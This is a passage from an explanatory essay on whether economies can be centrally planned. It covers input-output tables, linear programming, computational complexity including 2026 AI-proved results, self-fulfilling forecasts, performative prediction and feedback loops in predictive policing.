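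Many decisions also concern individuals. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues advise governments to check whether predictions are accurate enough for their purpose, and whether a complex model does better than a simple one. In the Dutch contest, 45% of the people who the best register model predicted would have a child did not have one. That might be acceptable for sending leaflets about nursery places, but an employer who used the same predictions to decide whom to promote would do serious harm.

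Averages over many possible histories are even less useful to a planner, who lives through only one. Across the eight Music Lab worlds, the more appealing songs did better on average. But a record company in one of those worlds would have had to decide how many copies to press before knowing which songs would become hits there.

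## Computing the plan

A planner with complete data, good forecasts and a settled goal must still work out which combination of actions is best. The difficulty depends on the problem's size and even more on its form. A computer can solve some planning problems with millions of unknowns in minutes, while for others with only a hundred yes-or-no choices, checking every combination would take longer than the age of the universe.

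### Input-output tables

The economist Wassily Leontief published the first input-output table of the American economy in 1936. Such a table records how much of each industry's product the other industries use. Suppose an economy has two industries, energy and manufacturing, and measures both products in billions of dollars at fixed prices. To produce one unit, each industry (in the columns) uses the following inputs (in the rows):

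| Input | Energy industry | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Manufactured goods | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Households want 50 units of energy and 30 of manufactured goods. The industries must produce more than that, because they use up part of their own output. If x₁ is the total output of energy and x₂ that of manufacturing, then

x₁ = 0.1x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 50

x₂ = 0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 30

Write A for the table of coefficients, d for the list of final demands and x for the list of outputs. The equations become x = Ax + d, and the solution is

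x = (I − A)⁻¹ d

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. The result is about 81.3 units of energy and 77.1 of manufactured goods. Of the energy, 8.1 units go back into the energy industry, 23.1 go to manufacturing and 50 reach households.

A planner can also find the answer in rounds. Making the 50 and 30 units for households uses 14 units of energy and 22 of manufactured goods. Producing these inputs takes another 8 and 11.6 units, and so on. Each round adds a little over half as much as the one before, so after ten rounds the totals are within about 0.1% of the exact answer.

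The method finds outputs that are consistent with each other, but it does not search for the best ones. It assumes each industry has only one way of producing, with inputs in fixed proportions, and it ignores limits on workers and machines.

### Linear programming and shadow prices

In 1938 a plywood trust in Leningrad asked the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to divide different kinds of wood among its machines. The method he published the following year belongs to what is now called linear programming, which finds the best value of a weighted sum when the limits are also weighted sums.

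Suppose a workshop has 80 boards and 100 hours of labour. A table takes one board and two hours and is worth 40. A chair takes one board and one hour and is worth 30. With x tables and y chairs, the workshop has to maximise

40x + 30y

subject to x + y ≤ 80 and 2x + y ≤ 100, where neither x nor y can be negative. The best plan is 20 tables and 60 chairs, worth 2,600. Making only tables would bring in 2,000, and making only chairs 2,400.

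One more board would let the workshop make 19 tables and 62 chairs, worth 2,620. The extra board is worth 20, although nobody has bought or sold it. By the same reasoning, one more hour is worth 10. Economists call these values shadow prices. A manager can use them to judge a new idea without recalculating the whole plan. A shelf that takes two boards and one hour uses resources worth 50, so it is worth making only if its value exceeds 50. But the prices hold only within limits. Once the workshop has 100 boards, it has no labour left to use more boards, and the shadow price of a board falls to zero.

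Mises objected that a state without markets for steel or machines could not know what they were worth. Shadow prices answer part of this objection, because a planner can calculate them from the recipes, the available resources and the values of the final products. But the planner must first have all of these numbers, including the 40 and the 30.

### From Lange's second to Shalizi's 60,000 years

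In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins objected that a planner would have to solve millions of equations, and that the answers would come too late to be useful. Lange returned to this objection in *The Computer and the Market*, an essay published in 1967, two years after his death. He now answered Hayek and Robbins, "so what's the trouble?" He argued that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and he saw the market as a calculating device from before the electronic age. Later in the essay, however, he admitted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer. He wanted to use computers mainly for long-term planning, which he thought markets did badly.

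In *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell estimated that, for an economy with about ten million products, a supercomputer of the time could calculate the labour needed to make each one in a matter of minutes. Their estimate relies on most products using only a few others directly, so that nearly all the entries in the input-output table are zero.

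Lange was right about equations of this kind, because the step-by-step method needs far fewer operations than the standard one. The standard method takes about two-thirds of n³ arithmetic operations to solve n equations. For ten million products, that would take 21 years on a machine that performs a trillion operations a second. If each product has 100 direct inputs, one round of the step-by-step method takes only about two billion operations, so the same machine could complete 30 rounds in a fraction of a second, plus the time needed to move the data.

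In his 2012 essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi asked how long a planner would need to solve a harder problem, using linear programming to find the best plan and not just one that balances. He assumed that a desktop computer could solve a problem with about 12 million variables, roughly the number of products in the Soviet economy, in one minute. For the standard methods, the guaranteed limit on running time grows with about the 3.5th power of the number of variables. Tracking 12 million products at 1,000 places would make the problem a thousand times larger, and at that limit it would take 32 billion minutes, or about 60,000 years.

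The result depends heavily on the power. The table starts from the same one-minute calculation and makes the problem a thousand times larger.

| Running time grows with | The larger problem takes |
|---|---|
| n | 17 hours |
| n² | 1.9 years |
| n^2.37 | 25 years |
| n^3.5 | 60,000 years |

In 2019, theorists proved a limit on computing time with a power of about 2.37, roughly the best power then known for multiplying large tables of numbers. OpenAI proved in October 2026 that 2.25 is enough for such multiplication, as the blog Computational Complexity reported in *Open No More* (2026). Such methods usually have so much overhead that nobody runs them. Practical programs gain more from tables that are mostly zeros, and often finish far sooner than the guaranteed limit. Shalizi's 60,000 years is therefore a warning against assuming that any plan can be scaled up, not a forecast of how long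 a real calculation would take.

His point about non-linearity is more lasting. Linear programming assumes that twice the output takes twice the inputs. Efficient methods still work if each extra unit costs more than the last, but they may fail if larger factories are cheaper per unit. Suppose making q units costs 10√q in factory A and 9√q in factory B, so that 100 units cost 100 in A and 90 in B. If a planner starts with everything in A, moving one unit to B raises the total cost to 108.5, so a search that moves in small steps and accepts only improvements never switches to B.

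### The 2026 algorithm for linear programming

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026), a mathematician who has worked on related problems for decades, counts it among the big news on the subject.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Linear programming has had such an algorithm since 1979, when the Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan analysed the ellipsoid method. As Huiberts, a researcher in optimisation, explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, this method was only weakly polynomial, meaning that the limit on the number of arithmetic steps rose with the number of digits in the data. If a planner recorded each factory's capacity to fifteen digits instead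 of five, the method might need more steps, even though the plan had no more products or constraints. For a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

This settles one of the main open questions in optimisation, but it matters much less for planning. Economic data rarely have more than a few meaningful digits, so dependence on digits was never the main obstacle. Planners also already had fast methods. The most widely taught, the simplex method, dates from 1947. It moves from one corner of the set of possible plans to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. In the abstract of a March talk, *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book*, Huiberts (2026) described the method as much faster than theory could explain.

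On the same day, OpenAI released another result, a proof that the shortest path between two corners can be extremely long. This means that no version of the simplex method that moves only along edges from corner to corner can be fast in every case. Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited. The smallest example has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real programs do not follow the textbook method strictly. For example, they change the limits slightly before they start, and Huiberts and her colleagues had already proved that simplex methods that do this run in polynomial time.

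### Undecidable, intractable and irreducible problems

Critics of planning sometimes say that an economy is "not computable", which can mean several different things.

| Barrier | Meaning | What a planner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidable | No algorithm gives the right answer in every case | Limit sizes or times, so that only finitely many possibilities remain |
| Intractable | Algorithms exist, but the worst cases take too long | Accept an approximate plan, or use special features of the actual case |
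| Irreducible | The only way to learn the outcome is to go through every step | Simulate the process faster than it happens |

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of the result, running forever if H outputs that D will stop and stopping if H outputs that D will run forever. H's output is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. But anyone can find out whether a program stops within an hour by running it for an hour. Most economic plans have deadlines and finite quantities, and for these a computer could in principle check every possibility.

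Some economists want to prove a result like Turing's for planning. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block et al., 2026) restates Mises's theory of human action in formal logic, with axioms about actors, actions, ends, things and times. It assumes that means are scarce, and that an actor who chooses ranks the relevant ends at each moment and is never indifferent between them. From such axioms it derives, for example, that choices have opportunity costs. It also finds that the familiar claim that each extra unit of a good serves a less urgent end needs five further premises, which prose versions leave unstated.

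Their system has a model in which Robinson Crusoe acts over endless time. A computer proof checker accepted this model, which shows that the axioms do not contradict one another, but not that they describe real people. The paper leaves "the undecidability of the global policy problem" to future research, along with production, exchange and money, so it does not prove that planning is undecidable. A proof would depend on what the general problem allows, such as unlimited time or quantities. It would show that no single method solves every case, but the particular case a country faces next year could still be solvable.

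Intractability is a more practical worry. A planner deciding whether to approve each of 60 projects has 2^60 possible combinations to consider. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second would need about 37 years to check them all. With 80 projects, it would need 38 million years. Each added project doubles the number of combinations, so a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more projects in the same time.

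Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. This is a crude measure, because an algorithm that takes n^1000 steps on an input of size n passes the test but is useless. *Galactus the Devourer* (Recht, 2026) traces the test's history. In 1965, the mathematician Jack Edmonds wanted to explain why his method for pairing up points in a network was better than trying every pairing. He called it a "good" algorithm because its running time grew with the fourth power of the number of points. Edmonds warned against making this a rigid test, but later theorists largely treated it as one.

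The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea of computational irreducibility, which means that the only way to find the result of a process is to work through every step. Compound interest is reducible, because a formula gives the value of 100 dollars after 50 years at 3% interest as 100 × 1.03^50, or about 438 dollars, without calculating the years in between. Wolfram found very simple rules for colouring rows of cells that seem to have no such formula, so the only way to know row one million is apparently to produce all the rows before it. Unlike sensitivity to small errors, this problem arises even when the first row is known exactly.

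If an economy is irreducible, a planner who wants to compare a thousand policies must run a thousand full simulations. That takes a lot of computing, but it is possible if the simulations run faster than the economy. Nobody has proved that economies are irreducible, and many economic quantities can be usefully summarized without most of the detail.

### Indivisible choices

Linear programming may produce a plan that includes four-fifths of a hospital. Suppose a town has a budget of 10. A bridge costs 6 and is worth 66, while a hospital and a school each cost 5 and are each worth 50. If the town could build fractions of projects, it would choose the bridge, which gives the most value for money, and four-fifths of a hospital, for a total of 106. Rounding down leaves only the bridge, worth 66. The best plan the town can build leaves out the bridge and includes the hospital and the school, for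 a total of 100.

Shadow prices fail here too. Let p be the price of a unit of budget. The town rejects the bridge only if p is at least 11 (66/6), and accepts both the hospital and the school only if p is at most 10. No price meets both conditions, so managers who each responded correctly to a single price would not arrive at the best plan. This is true whether a central board sets the price or it emerges in a market.

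Problems of this kind, called integer programs, are NP-hard in general. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and P is the class it can solve quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, though no one has proved it. If they are, no algorithm can be both fast and exact on every integer program.

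Some versions of an NP-hard problem can be manageable in practice. With a single budget, as in the town's case, a planner can get within 1% of the best value in polynomial time. The problem can become much harder when many rules link the projects, for example that a factory needs a railway or that two roads cannot cross.

### What changed in complexity theory in 2026

Arguments that planning is intractable often rest on conjectures, and in 2026 AI systems refuted several that experts had widely believed. One was the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which states that the worst-case time needed to solve the satisfiability problem grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no choices involved. The problem consists of deciding whether some set of these choices meets a list of conditions, each involving three of them. OpenAI announced a refutation in October, and Anthropic published its own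 soon afterwards. A simpler proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, followed within a month.

The new algorithm is still far from polynomial. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that it offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into satisfiability creates too many extra variables. The algorithm would not help with any real satisfiability problem either. Recht, who asked ChatGPT to explain the paper, reports that it tries every combination unless the number of variables exceeds 10^(10^25), which is far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the universe.

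Two other conjectures concerned problems that computers already solve in polynomial time. One is to find the shortest route between every pair of places in a network, which matters for deliveries. The usual method takes time proportional to n³ for n places. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes a two-year-old draft that described a widespread belief that no method could improve on the power of 3. Results from OpenAI and Anthropic had made the draft out of date by the time it appeared in November 2026. But a lower power may save little time. If it fell only to 2.9995, for example, the calculation for a million places would take about 0.7% less time, even with no extra overhead.

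Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 24 November 2026, when the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) discussed it in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. His confidence that the two classes differ had dropped from 97% to 95% after the exponential time hypothesis was disproved, then risen to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI proved that algebraic versions of the two classes differ. He thought a proof for P and NP themselves might come soon, but would not guess when.

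These results weaken any argument against planning that treats an unproved conjecture as fact. They have not yet made any realistic economic plan easier to compute. Even a proof that P equals NP might not make one easier to compute if the resulting algorithm had a running time like n^1000.

### Approximate plans

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern, is the best general reply to claims of intractability. Writers such as Ramez Naam had argued that greater intelligence would bring little benefit because many real problems get steeply harder as they grow. Gwern objects that hardness theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, whereas people usually need good answers in ordinary cases.

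The travelling salesman problem is the clearest example. Researchers have found the shortest route for one case with 85,900 cities, even though the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one.

Gwern also notes that people can change a problem to suit a machine. A warehouse owner can put barcodes on the floor so that robots can always determine their position. A planner could similarly standardise parts or lorry sizes to reduce the number of combinations, but this would give people less choice.

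Some approximations are also hard to find. OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, it implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard method's approximation is NP-hard. Suppose a planner wants to use as few repair depots as possible while giving every road a depot on at least one end. A simple method picks any road without a depot, puts one at each end, and repeats until every road has one. It never uses more than twice the minimum number. If P and NP differ, the theorem means that no fast method can guarantee staying within even 1.99 times the minimum on every network. Real road networks may be much easier than the worst ones, so a planner may usually get closer to the minimum than it can guarantee.

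A small loss in total value can hide a serious local failure. A route that is 0.05% longer than the shortest one is nearly as good, but if an economic plan fails to supply 0.05% of the parts needed and those are all the bearings for railway wagons, the wagons stop. An approximate plan therefore has to balance supply and demand for each essential product, or keep enough stock to cover the gap.

Greater precision soon stops being useful, however, because the data are imprecise as well. In the two-industry example, if manufacturing really uses 0.42 units of its own product per unit of output instead of 0.40, the required output of manufactured goods rises about 4%, from 77.1 to 80.1. A planner who knows the coefficients only to within a few per cent therefore gains little by removing the last 0.05% of error from the calculation.

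### Whether the equations describe a society

Gwern's argument covers cases in which the problem is stated correctly and only the search is hard. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that no one can state the problem correctly when it involves complex systems. They apply this mainly to human-level AI, which they think engineers could build only by emulating the human brain and nervous system in software. Such an emulation would need a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves, and they argue that no such model is possible for a complex system such as the brain. They conclude that human-level AI is impossible, and so is the singularity, which would require it.

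In their view, complex systems obey the laws of physics, but people cannot use those laws to analyse how such systems behave. They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. Overcoming the obstacle would take a discovery more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and they see no proposal for one.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that only an emulation of the brain could reach human-level intelligence. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, without a predictive model of anyone's brain. The premise about models is harder for a planner to avoid. Chess programs and theorem provers work with rules that people have stated exactly, but a planner needs a model of a society, which contains millions of interacting brains. If that model is wrong, even a perfect solution to its equations produces a bad plan.

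How much this premise rules out depends on what the model has to predict. If the model has to reproduce everything a society does, Landgrebe and Smith are very probably right that nobody can build it. If it only has to predict next week's electricity demand to within a few per cent, simple models already do this, even though the electricity system depends on the decisions of millions of people. Their argument therefore counts against a single plan for everything but leaves many limited plans possible. Faster algorithms do not help with the single plan, because the difficulty is in building the model, which has to happen before any calculation.

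### Markets face the same hardness

Economists often describe the ideal market outcome as an equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand for every good. In 1954, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that such prices exist under certain conditions, but their proof gave no practical way to find them. In 1960, Herbert Scarf showed that the obvious method, raising the prices of scarce goods and lowering the prices of plentiful ones, can fail even with three goods. In his example, the prices cycle forever. This is a problem for Lange's planning board, which was supposed to adjust prices this way, and for anyone who expects markets to reach equilibrium by the same method.

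Computer scientists later found efficient methods for finding an equilibrium in some simple markets, such as those in which each buyer values every extra unit of a good as much as the first. For markets in which people want goods in fixed proportions, such as one left shoe with one right shoe, they proved that finding an equilibrium is as hard as a large group of problems that researchers have long believed to have no fast general solution.

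Such results limit markets too. The computer scientist Kamal Jain remarked that if a laptop cannot find an equilibrium, the market cannot find it either. Defenders of markets can reply that a market uses billions of brains at once. This helps a great deal with large problems that people can split into separate parts, but hardly at all with those in which the number of combinations grows exponentially. If eight billion people each checked a different share of the combinations, they could handle only about 33 more yes-or-no choices than one person could in the same time.

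Markets work anyway because they don't have to find an exact equilibrium. In *The Complexity of Exchange* (2005), Robert Axtell showed that people who trade in small groups, whenever a trade benefits everyone in the group, can fairly quickly reach a state in which no further trade would benefit everyone involved. The result depends on who meets whom, and people who started with the same goods can end up with different amounts of wealth. A planner can also settle for less than the best plan. Hardness theorems alone therefore don't show that either markets or planning is better, and a critic who uses them against planning has to explain why a market's approximate answer would be better than a planner's.

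## People who react to predictions and plans

People can change an outcome by reacting to a forecast of it, whereas an eclipse forecast has no effect on the moon. If a government forecasts a sugar shortage, shoppers may stock up and cause one, or importers may order more and prevent it. Good data and fast computers do not remove this difficulty.

### Whether a public forecast can come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with von Neumann, published a book on economic forecasting in 1928. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), he argued that any forecast published with authority would invalidate itself by causing economic activity that changed the outcome. He compared the problem to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. If Holmes expects Moriarty to wait at the last station, he gets off the train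 earlier, but Moriarty may foresee that too. According to Mises Wire's *The Origin of Games* (2005), Morgenstern also thought historical events were too different and too dependent on one another for the statistical methods of his time.

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered the objection that people react to predictions. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, while Simon studied elections, in which voters may switch to the predicted winner or to the predicted loser. Let R(p) be the outcome after a forecaster publishes the forecast p. The forecast is self-consistent if R(p) = p, meaning that it comes true after people react to it.

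Suppose a traffic service publishes the share p of commuters it expects on a certain road, and the share who then use the road is

R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

If the share of people who come is 0.8 − 0.6 × the forecast share, a forecast of 0.8 keeps so many away that only 0.32 come. A forecast of 0.5 comes true, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. A self-consistent forecast, meaning one that comes true after people react to it, exists whenever the reaction has no sudden jumps. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range.

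The service could look for this point by publishing each day's result as the next day's forecast. Each correction multiplies the error by −0.6, so the error shrinks. If commuters react more strongly, with R(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p, a forecast of 0.5 is still self-consistent, but each correction multiplies the error by −1.2, so the error grows.

| Forecast | R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p | R(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p |
|---|---|---|
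| First | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Third | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Fourth | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Fifth | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Sixth | 0.48 | 0.38 |

With the stronger reaction, the swings grow until the forecasts alternate between an empty road and a full one. The service can avoid this by making smaller corrections. If it moves the forecast only halfway towards each result, the forecasts go from 0.55 to 0.495 and then to 0.5005.

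The 1954 result shows that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole economic model, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a more general model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not even exist unless it relies on a very narrow class of data.

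More than one forecast can also be self-consistent. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a jam, from people who do the same, such as depositors in a bank run. If depositors withdraw their money only when they expect others to, either "nobody will withdraw" or "everybody will withdraw" can come true. A forecaster whom everyone believes can then make a correct public forecast without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

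### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning with *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. People may also react on purpose. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions customers who change their finances to get a better credit score.

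Developers normally look for the model with the smallest average error on data from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using it. A model's performative risk is its average error on D(θ), the data it helps to create. This leads to two different standards:

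- A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces.
- A model is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

When data change, developers usually retrain the model on the latest cases, as the traffic service did. A stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

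ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the error curve bends upwards around the best settings, and β limits how much the slope of that curve changes when the data change. In the road example, with squared errors, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1, which allows a reaction of 0.6 but not one of 1.2. Retraining can still converge when the condition fails, but convergence is no longer guaranteed.

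The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Commuters who have learned to distrust the traffic service would break this assumption. A planner can rarely calculate ε in advance, because it depends on how people would respond to models that nobody has used yet.

### Accurate forecasts with bad results

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model need not be optimal. The same arithmetic applies to a hypothetical school where half the pupils are strong and half are weak. If the school forecast a 50% chance of passing for everyone, 70% of the strong pupils and 30% of the weak ones would pass. Because teachers and pupils respond to the forecast, each pupil's chance of passing moves by a fifth of the gap between the forecast and 50%.

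If a school forecasts a 75% chance of passing for strong pupils and 25% for weak ones, exactly those shares pass, so the forecasts are stable. Their average squared error is 0.1875. Forecasts of 83% and 17% have a lower error, 0.1833, although about 77% of strong pupils and 23% of weak ones then pass. A school that cared only about reducing this error would exaggerate its forecasts, and more of its weak pupils would fail.

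Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce performative risk: learning, which fits the data as they are, and steering, which moves the data to where they are easier to predict. The exaggerated forecasts do better than the stable ones only because they change who passes. On the results that the stable forecasts produced, the exaggerated ones would have had an error of 0.1944, worse than the stable forecasts' error.

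The difference is small here because the pupils' reaction is weak. Under further conditions on how errors are measured, Perdomo and colleagues proved that the gap between the settings of stable and optimal models shrinks in proportion to ε. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that with stronger reactions, stable models can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. In one of its examples, retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

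*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) goes further than the 1954 result because it also covers reactions with sudden jumps. Such jumps are common. School counsellors, for example, often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chances fall below a fixed threshold. The paper gives the example of an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is right, but a forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a tiny amount more will be right on average, because the event happens about 51% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second.

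Perdomo proved that such forecasts can be found efficiently no matter how the predictions affect outcomes, as long as outcomes stay within known limits. Over many rounds, an algorithm makes a forecast, compares it with the outcome and adjusts its rule. The final forecaster picks at random among the rules used in those rounds. In the standard case, running four times as many rounds halves the upper bound on the error.

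This is a strong answer to Morgenstern for situations that recur many times and in which people keep reacting the same way, but it helps much less with a single national plan. A forecast can also match the outcomes on average and still be worthless. In Perdomo's example, the random forecaster always forecasts about 50%, which explains none of the variation in outcomes. Its average squared error is 0.25, the worst possible in that example. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have an error of only 0.01, because it would make the event almost never or almost always happen.

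The more a prediction changes people's behaviour, the harder it is to learn from the results. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues studied what an app's developers can infer about all potential users from existing ones when both groups react to the app's predictions. In the worst case, existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the only data its developers can check. Rodemann and colleagues proved limits on the resulting error and illustrated them with data on job training. They also found that retraining on data already distorted by predictions can tighten these limits.

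### Rules that fail when the policy changes

People can react to a policy without hearing any forecast. In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to compare economic policies. Economists estimated the statistical rules in these models from past data and assumed that the rules would still hold under a new policy. Lucas's objection, now known as the Lucas critique, was that the rules reflect people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect.

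The classic case is the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, is

6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

because firms that see prices rise unexpectedly mistake this for higher demand and hire more workers. For years, inflation varies around 2%, and people expect 2%. Unemployment is 6% when inflation is 2% and 5% when inflation is 4%. An analyst concludes that the government can keep unemployment at 5% by accepting inflation of 4%. The government tries this, people come to expect 4%, and unemployment returns to 6% with higher inflation than before.

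The analyst's rule had fitted every past year perfectly, so neither more data from those years nor a more powerful algorithm that looked only for patterns in them would have revealed the mistake. The planner needs to know how people form expectations and make choices, and has to hope that this stays the same under the new policy.

The critique does not establish how large the effect is in any particular case. Keynesian economists, for example, doubted that it explained why unemployment and inflation rose together in the 1970s. A planner can also try a policy on a small scale first, though people may respond differently to a temporary local scheme than to a permanent national one. A family that would not move house for a two-year rent subsidy might move for a lifelong one.

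### Patrols that create their own records

Predictive policing systems use crime records to forecast where crime will occur, so that police can patrol there. Officers record the crimes they find, and the systems use those records in later forecasts. *To predict and serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, examines this loop using drug crimes in Oakland, California. Police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two groups of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere, although estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly.

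Lum and Isaac ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large supplier of such systems, on the Oakland records. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. They then simulated police finding 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm's forecasts for the targeted places rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

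In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explain the loop with a simple model. An urn contains red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day, an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. When both areas have the same crime rate, the patrols settle at a split that depends on chance and on the starting records.

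If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to another, a system that assigns patrols based on recorded crime will eventually send them all to the second area. With equal patrols, the second area produces 11 records for every 10 from the first. It therefore gets more patrols, which produce still more records, and nothing reverses the shift.

Ensign and colleagues applied the model to Oakland and compared the area that had the most recorded incidents with two others. They assumed that each area's share of patrols should match its share of crime. The last row of the table follows from their formula for the case where residents' reports and police discoveries count equally.

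| | Area with the second-most records | Randomly chosen area |
|---|---|---|
| Past incidents (609 in the top area) | 379 | 7 |
| Estimated drug incidents a day (3.69 in the top area) | 2.82 | 2.36 |
| Correct share of patrols for the top area | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Share in the model, police discoveries only | 100% | 100% |
| Share in the model, with residents' reports | about 60% | about 66% |

Reports from residents therefore remove most, but not all, of the error. Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If police spend 90% of their time in one area, the system should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there. In their simulations, this brought the patrols close to the correct shares. The correction assumes that police and residents record crime in proportion to how much there is, which may not be true.

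A real trial gave less cause for concern. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, either an algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, gave officers a map of twenty small target areas in their division. The ethnic make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests in the target areas were about twice as common on the algorithm's days, but so was crime, and there were no more arrests per crime.

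Two of these researchers had helped develop PredPol's method, but random assignment makes the comparison fairly strong evidence about the method's immediate effects. The comparison cannot show whether arrests were biased on both kinds of day. It is also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop that builds over months, since the algorithm and the analysts presumably drew on the same growing records.

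The Los Angeles system forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. PredPol told the news site Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not forecast drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The findings from Oakland and Los Angeles are therefore compatible. The loop is most dangerous where a crime is recorded only if an officer sees it. Brantingham and colleagues themselves advise pessimism about systems that use arrests or crimes recorded at officers' discretion.

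### Prediction as steering

Planners can often allow for people's reactions, as the traffic service does when it makes smaller corrections. They can also use these reactions to influence people. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "performative power" for how much a platform can change participants' behaviour through its predictions, and suggest that the measure could help competition authorities. A navigation service can move traffic from one road to another if most drivers use it, but can only observe traffic if few do.

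A model can steer people's behaviour without anyone intending it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, cited in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), report that the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing financial options, "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. The 2026 paper criticises computer scientists for treating performativity as a technical problem to solve by finding an equilibrium, and argues that institutions need to stay involved for as long as a system is in use. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also calls for governance alongside better algorithms, and proposes rating models by how strongly they can change their surroundings and how serious the changes would be.

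Accurate predictions are therefore weaker evidence for the calculability claim than they seem. A planner with enough power over people can be right because it understands them or because it has made them easier to predict. One way to tell the difference is to keep some predictions private. A school could make forecasts for all its pupils, show teachers a random half of them, and compare the results. A government cannot do this with a national inflation forecast, because there is no otherwise identical country that has not heard the forecast.

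Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can make the problem worse, since a forecaster may prefer whichever self-consistent outcome is easiest to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) examines ways to avoid this. In its model of a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen, forecasts come close to self-consistent ones if each trader has little influence. Spreading forecasting among many people therefore limits each person's power to steer the outcome, which central planning would concentrate.

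Even an honest forecaster may have to choose which outcome to bring about. If a central bank knows that depositors will believe its forecast, it can correctly predict either calm or a run on the banks. Because both forecasts would be accurate, the central bank has to decide which outcome it wants.

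## Choosing the goal

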